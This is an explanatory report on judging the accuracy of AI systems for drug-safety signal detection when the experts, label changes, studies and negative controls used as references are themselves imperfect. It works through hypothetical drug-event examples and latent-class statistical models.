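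The main US text on AI credibility is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a January 2025 draft marked as nonbinding and "Not for Implementation". It was still a draft in February 2026 (Davies, 2026, *The FDA*). FDA would list a final version in its *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which teams should check before citing the draft. The draft's framework is meant for AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a product (Craven, 2025, *AI in drug development*). It may therefore matter more for an assessment a company submits than for its internal sorting of alerts.

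The draft rates a model's risk by its influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. If an AI only summarises the velorine reports and a reviewer reads them all, its influence is low. If it closes the velorine-pancreatitis pair and nobody looks again, its influence and the consequences of an error are both high, and the evidence for the model should be correspondingly strong. The draft also has a section on keeping a model credible throughout its use.

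The CIOMS report has the most detailed advice on pharmacovigilance but no legal force. Durand (2025), in *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, notes that its views do not necessarily represent the policies of the members' institutions. The same caution applies to *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a journal article by four FDA researchers. They argue that final decisions must remain under human oversight, and that organisations should decide explicitly where people review the model's output and how to handle disagreements with it.

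## What agreement shows about reliability

A company whose AI agrees well with its experts will want to call the AI reliable, in the everyday sense that its answers are usually right as well as consistent. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI mostly gave the same answers as the experts on the test pairs.
2. The experts' answers were mostly right.
3. The AI's answers were therefore mostly right.
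4. The AI will do as well on new pairs.

A team that compares an AI's decisions with expert judgement measures how well the two agree. It usually has not checked whether the experts were right, because if it could, it would not need them as a reference. The AI's performance on new drug-event pairs depends on how closely they resemble the test pairs, and results on long-known reactions are a poor guide to performance on emerging ones.

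Even if the experts were mostly right, it follows only loosely that the AI was. Suppose the two disagree on a share *d* of yes-or-no decisions, and the experts are wrong on a share *w*. The AI's error rate can then be anywhere between these limits:

Lowest = the difference between *d* and *w*

Highest = *d* + *w*

If the AI and the experts disagree on 9.5% of pairs and the experts are wrong on 6.5%, the AI's error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 16%, or from about half the experts' rate to more than twice it. The AI's rate is highest if the experts are right in every disagreement, because the AI is then wrong in all of those cases and also shares all the experts' errors. It is lowest if the disagreements include as many of the experts' errors as possible.

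### A better AI that looks worse

Suppose a panel of experts and an AI each judge 1,000 drug-event pairs, and the drug really causes the event in 100 of them. The panel recognises 80% of the causal pairs (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly clears 95% of the others (its specificity). The AI manages 90% and 97%. Their errors are independent, so among causal pairs, and likewise among the others, a panel error makes an AI error neither more nor less likely. On average, they would give these answers:

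| | Causal | Not causal | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 72 | 1 | 73 |
| Panel yes, AI no | 8 | 44 | 52 |
| Panel no, AI yes | 18 | 26 | 44 |
| Both say no | 2 | 829 | 831 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The AI is right on 96.3% of the pairs and the panel on 93.5%, but the team sees only the last column. The panel said yes to 125 pairs and the AI to 73 of these, so the AI appears to have a sensitivity of 59%. It seems to have missed 52 signals, but 44 of these were false alarms by the panel. Kappa is 0.55, which is usually labelled "moderate".

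The distortion grows as true reactions become rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs were causal, most of the panel's positive answers would be wrong, and the AI's apparent sensitivity would be 15%, even though the panel and the AI would be just as good as before at recognising causal and non-causal pairs.

Changing the reference can change the conclusion in real studies too. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports that the apparent benefit of AI help for non-expert annotators depended strongly on whether the reference was valid. An apparent link between extraversion and lower accuracy also disappeared when the researchers rescored the same decisions against a corrected reference. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists showed only slight to fair agreement on which of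 an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist served as the reference.

The same work reserves "sensitivity" for comparisons with an adjudicated reference that clinicians set in advance and independently of the AI, and recommends "positive percent agreement" for other comparisons. The example of the 1,000 pairs suggests a stricter rule, because that panel was independent and still made a good AI look poor. The statement "The AI agreed with 59% of the panel's positive decisions" is accurate however good the panel is.

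### Errors the AI shares with the experts

An AI that copied every one of the panel's errors would score 100% against the panel, while being right on only 93.5% of the pairs. A careless copy can also look better than an independent AI. Suppose another system gives the panel's answer except on a random 3% of pairs, where it gives the opposite:

| System | Agreement with the panel | Right answers |
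|---|---|---|
| Independent AI | 90.5% | 96.3% |
| Exact copy of the panel | 100% | 93.5% |
| Copy with 3% random slips | 97% | 90.9% |

A team that chose by agreement would prefer the careless copy to the independent AI and get more than twice as many wrong answers.

Most real systems probably lie between independence and copying. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that dependent errors can bias apparent performance in either direction. In the example, with the true accuracy of both the AI and the panel unchanged, the AI's apparent sensitivity could be as low as 56% if their errors overlapped as little as possible and as high as 86% if they overlapped as much as possible.

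In drug safety, the AI and the experts are likely to make some of the same errors because they read the same sparse reports. If doctors rarely record how much their patients drink, both may blame velorine for pancreatitis that alcohol caused.

In an opinion article, *Rethinking drug safety signal detection and causality assessment*, Chhikara and Hammad (2025) argue that people with poor access to health care, or little trust in it, may report fewer reactions, which can make a drug look safe for them. They mention that severe skin reactions associated with the gene variant HLA-B*1502 are much more common in East Asian patients. If a database contains few such patients, experts and AI could both overlook the risk.

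Many systems also learn from past expert decisions, as Bayer's did. Ball and colleagues describe FDA models trained on experts' classifications of case reports, and another trained to recognise the reports that FDA reviewers had included when recommending label changes. Training on many decisions can average out experts' random errors, so a model may become more accurate than any one expert, but it will still reproduce errors that the experts make consistently.

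Language models were probably trained on many of the same reviews, textbooks and labels that the experts have read. If an influential review wrongly attributed a reaction to the underlying disease, the model and the experts may both repeat the mistake and cite the review as evidence.

Using a second AI as a check doesn't solve this, because AI systems can share standards. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, asked scientists and AI models to judge reviewers' points about scientific papers. When judging whether a point was significant, the models agreed with one another at an AC1 of 0.83 to 0.88, but with the scientists at only 0.43 to 0.55, close to the 0.44 among the scientists. The researchers had no direct evidence on whether the models' shared standard was closer to the truth than the human one.

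### Later label changes as the standard

A team can avoid relying on its own panel by waiting to see which reactions regulators add to the label, but this takes time. *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* gives a median of four years to regulatory action on a safety event.

The diabetes drug exenatide is a real counterpart to velorine. According to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, it went on sale in the United States in April 2005. The FDA issued advisory information about pancreatitis in October 2007, and the label's precautions section included it from January 2008. Anyone checking an AI against the label in 2006 would have counted a warning about exenatide and pancreatitis as a false alarm.

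The people who decide on label changes are also experts, and they often work from the same kind of evidence as the panel. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes that there is no universally accepted gold standard for telling a true risk from a false signal, and that about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous case reports. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 172 signals that Europe's PRAC assessed between 2012 and 2016. Of these, 101 led to a change in the product information, and for 43% of those the only evidence was case reports. If the reports are misleading, a company's panel, its AI and the regulator may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

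Label changes also depend on more than whether the drug causes the event. Insani and colleagues found that, after adjustment for other factors, signals about serious events had about four times the odds of leading to a label change (95% interval 1.3 to 13.9). Drugs may cause some serious events more often than other events, but seriousness is also a reason to warn doctors while the evidence is still uncertain. In the United States, outsiders cannot easily separate these two influences because, as Harpaz and colleagues point out, the FDA does not document how its panels combine the evidence to reach a labelling decision.

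The signals that people choose to pursue also shape the labels. Suppose that, of the 1,000 pairs, only the 125 that the panel approved go to full assessment, and that this assessment is always right. The labels then gain the 80 real reactions among them, while the 20 that the panel missed stay off. Scoring both sides against these labels gives:

| | True recall | Recall by labels | True precision | Precision by labels |
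|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 80% | 100% | 64% | 64% |
| AI | 90% | 90% | 77% | 62% |

The AI is better than the panel on both measures but looks worse because of how the labels were made. They omit the reactions that the panel missed, so those misses aren't counted, and the 18 real reactions that only the AI found count as false alarms. In practice, the distortion will usually be smaller, because regulators, other companies and researchers will find some of the reactions that one panel missed. Norén and colleagues describe the influence of signal detection on the reference used to evaluate it as a significant challenge for studies that follow new signals as they arise.

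### Epidemiological studies

An epidemiological study compares how often an event occurs with and without a drug, so it does not depend on who decided to send a report. That makes it a more independent standard than a label change based on case reports, but many signals have no adequate study.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) looked for published research on 82 potential signals that the FDA had reported in 2014 and 2015. Of the 1,712 relevant publications, 70% were case reports or case series. The researchers found relevant research for 57 of the resolved signals, and at least one study corroborated the FDA's action for only 17 of these. Four signals had a relevant assessment from Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying health data, and none of these corroborated the FDA's action.

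To explain the low figures, the researchers suggest that the FDA may have had unpublished evidence, or that signals may need more thorough evaluation. The figures do not show that the agency was usually wrong. Under either explanation, a team that wants to score an AI against independent studies has too few usable answers.

Studies can also fail to detect a real reaction. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* used British health records to test a method that compares each patient's risk while taking a drug with the same patient's risk at other times. In 1998, labels already listed tendinitis, an inflammation of the tendons, as a reaction to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The method found evidence of this reaction in data from 2017 and 2018, but not in data from 1997 and 1998. A team that treated the earlier result as the truth would have marked a correct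 expert decision as wrong. However, 5 of the method's 14 alerts in the earlier period concerned reactions that the labels did not yet mention.

### Negative controls that may be real reactions

Researchers test whether an AI is right to close drug-event pairs by using negative controls, which are pairs with no known evidence that the drug causes the event.

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) produced a reference set of 165 positive and 234 negative drug-event pairs, covering acute liver injury, acute kidney injury, heart attack and upper gastrointestinal bleeding. *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* used the set as recently as 2025 to study language models' knowledge of drug reactions.

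Of the 233 negative controls in the 2013 version, 21 did not meet the set's own criteria. For another 19, case reports or observational evidence linked the drug to the event. In all, 40 (17%) were wrong or possibly wrong. The criteria were also inconsistent for pairs supported only by case reports, which counted as positive if a particular reference book cited the reports and as negative if it did not.

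If all 40 were real reactions, a perfect AI would flag them, and its apparent specificity would be 193 out of 233, or 83%. An AI that repeated the reference book's omissions could score higher. Some of the 40 links rest on weak evidence, so the distortion is probably smaller, but it could easily exceed the difference between two competing systems' scores.

Expert review removes some doubtful controls. *Assessing Negative Control Exposure Outcome Pair Selection Strategies on a Replication Study* (Voss, 2019) describes a comparison of the anticoagulants dabigatran and warfarin for which physicians reviewed 179 candidate outcomes, agreed on 120 and ended up with 113 negative controls. They rejected, for example, a drop in blood pressure on standing up, because both drugs can cause bleeding, which can lower blood pressure. A search for reports linking either drug directly to that outcome might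 miss this indirect effect. But the physicians disagreed on the other 59 outcomes, which shows that using negative controls still requires expert judgement.

A stricter rule requires that no drug in the same class lists the event. In the US counterpart of the British health-records study, also titled *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, the researchers chose their 58 negative controls this way. They still called the choice particularly challenging because knowledge of drug safety keeps changing. A whole class can also share a reaction that nobody has discovered.

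### Estimating accuracy without a perfect standard

A latent-class model is a statistical method for estimating the accuracy of several raters when nobody knows the right answers. It treats the right answer for each case as a hidden category and estimates each rater's accuracy from how often the raters give each combination of answers.

Suppose two experts and an AI answer yes or no, and their errors are independent. The probability that both experts say yes and the AI says no is:

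*p* × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

Here *p* is the share of causal pairs, and Se and Sp are each rater's sensitivity and specificity. The first half of the formula covers causal pairs and the second half covers the rest. Three raters can produce eight combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and *p*), so software can search for the values that fit best.

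Agreement between two raters is not enough to estimate how accurate each one is. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, points out that two raters supply three numbers for five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. The totals from the 1,000 pairs in the example fit the true values, but they fit equally well if the panel is perfect and the AI has 59% sensitivity and 95% specificity, or if the AI is perfect and the panel has 63% sensitivity and 94% specificity.

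One solution is to compare two groups of pairs with different shares of true reactions, assuming that each rater is equally accurate in both. Spencer describes how other researchers did this for judges and juries, using trials for burglary and car theft. They estimated that judges found 0% of innocent defendants guilty, but the standard error was 40 percentage points, so the estimate was almost worthless.

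With three or more raters, the result depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. In the model, agreement counts as evidence that the raters are correct unless the analyst includes another explanation for it. If three systems all made exactly the same errors as the panel, they would agree on every pair, and the model would estimate that all three were perfectly accurate.

Spencer gives two examples in which researchers could compare such estimates with the right answers. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests. In the other, 954 graduates answered three differently worded questions about poor grades, and the researchers checked their answers against university records.

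| Error | Latent-class estimate | Compared with the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First hearing test: healthy people called impaired | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| First hearing test: impaired people missed | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| "Worst grade" question: graduates who did not report a D or F | 1.2% | 25.0% |

Graduates who conceal a poor grade will probably do so on all three questions, so their false answers agree and the model counts them as true. Similarly, if the experts and the AI all overlooked the same alternative cause, the model would count their shared mistake as correct. The hidden category is whatever best explains the raters' agreement. For case files, this could be how well a reaction is documented rather than whether the drug caused it.

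Analysts can allow for dependence between errors, but they have to decide where it occurs. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients with fever in Thailand. Four were blood tests that could share errors, and the fifth was a bacterial culture. The estimated sensitivity of the culture changed with the assumption:

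| Where the blood tests' errors may be related | Estimated sensitivity of culture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61% | 53% to 69% |
| In infected patients | 60% | 52% to 69% |
| In uninfected patients | 74% | 59% to 97% |
| In both groups | 67% | 57% to 79% |

The last model predicted the data best, but the two models with dependence in one group came close, so good fit was a weak guide to whether the sensitivity was nearer 60% or 74%. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid choosing between models by including every possible link between two tests and shrinking the weak ones towards zero. This worked reasonably well when errors were related in only one group, but the calculations often failed to converge when the pattern was more complex.

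Keddie and colleagues simulated data with known answers and found that treating an imperfect reference as perfect underestimated the specificity of the blood tests by 10 to 20 percentage points. They conclude that wrongly assuming independent errors is much better than assuming a perfect reference. However, half of their simulated patients were infected, and one test was independent of the others. Neither condition is likely to hold for safety signals, so this ranking of the two methods may not apply to them.

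Knowing the truth for even a few cases helps a lot. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarises work by the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd. They found it almost impossible to tell from the data which assumption about dependence was right, but the choice of assumption hardly affected the estimates once a small percentage of cases had a gold-standard result. For drug safety, this could mean commissioning a large study on each of a random sample of drug-event pairs, including some that everybody had closed. Few companies would pay for that, and some of the studies would still be inconclusive.

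### Experts or outcomes

The argument that expert judgement is the only workable standard is partly practical. Someone has to decide this month whether a possible link between velorine and pancreatitis deserves full assessment, and an outcome known in four years comes too late for that decision. A full assessment can also be justified even if velorine later proves harmless.

Experts can also explain their reasons, which a label change does not record. Insani and colleagues mention a suspected link between brain tumours and two anti-inflammatory drugs, adalimumab and infliximab. Assessors rejected it partly because the drugs' molecules are probably too large to pass from the blood into the brain. Reviewers can check an AI's answer against this kind of argument straight away. Regulators also rely on expert judgement, so validating an AI against outcomes often means checking it against a different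 group of experts.

The second group usually has more evidence, though, which is the main argument for using outcomes. Agreement with a panel can show at most that an AI matches the panel, not that it is better. Expert reasoning is also hard to use as a specification. Ball and colleagues write that nobody has fully set out how reviewers combine the facts of a case to infer causation, which leaves no agreed basis for verifying an algorithm.

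Norén and colleagues consider tests on historical signals probably the best available way to evaluate automated methods. *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* took this approach in 2026, using reactions added to US drug labels between 2016 and 2019. It noted that earlier large reference sets had lacked consistent quality and accurate dates.

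Fresh expert judgements are therefore enough if a company wants its AI to sort alerts as its reviewers do, but the company needs evidence from outside the panel to claim that the AI does better. Such evidence is most useful where the AI and the panel disagree, since errors they share don't affect the comparison. In the example, the team would have to investigate the 44 pairs that only the AI flagged as thoroughly as the 52 that only the panel flagged. Eighteen of the 44 are real reactions that the panel had closed.
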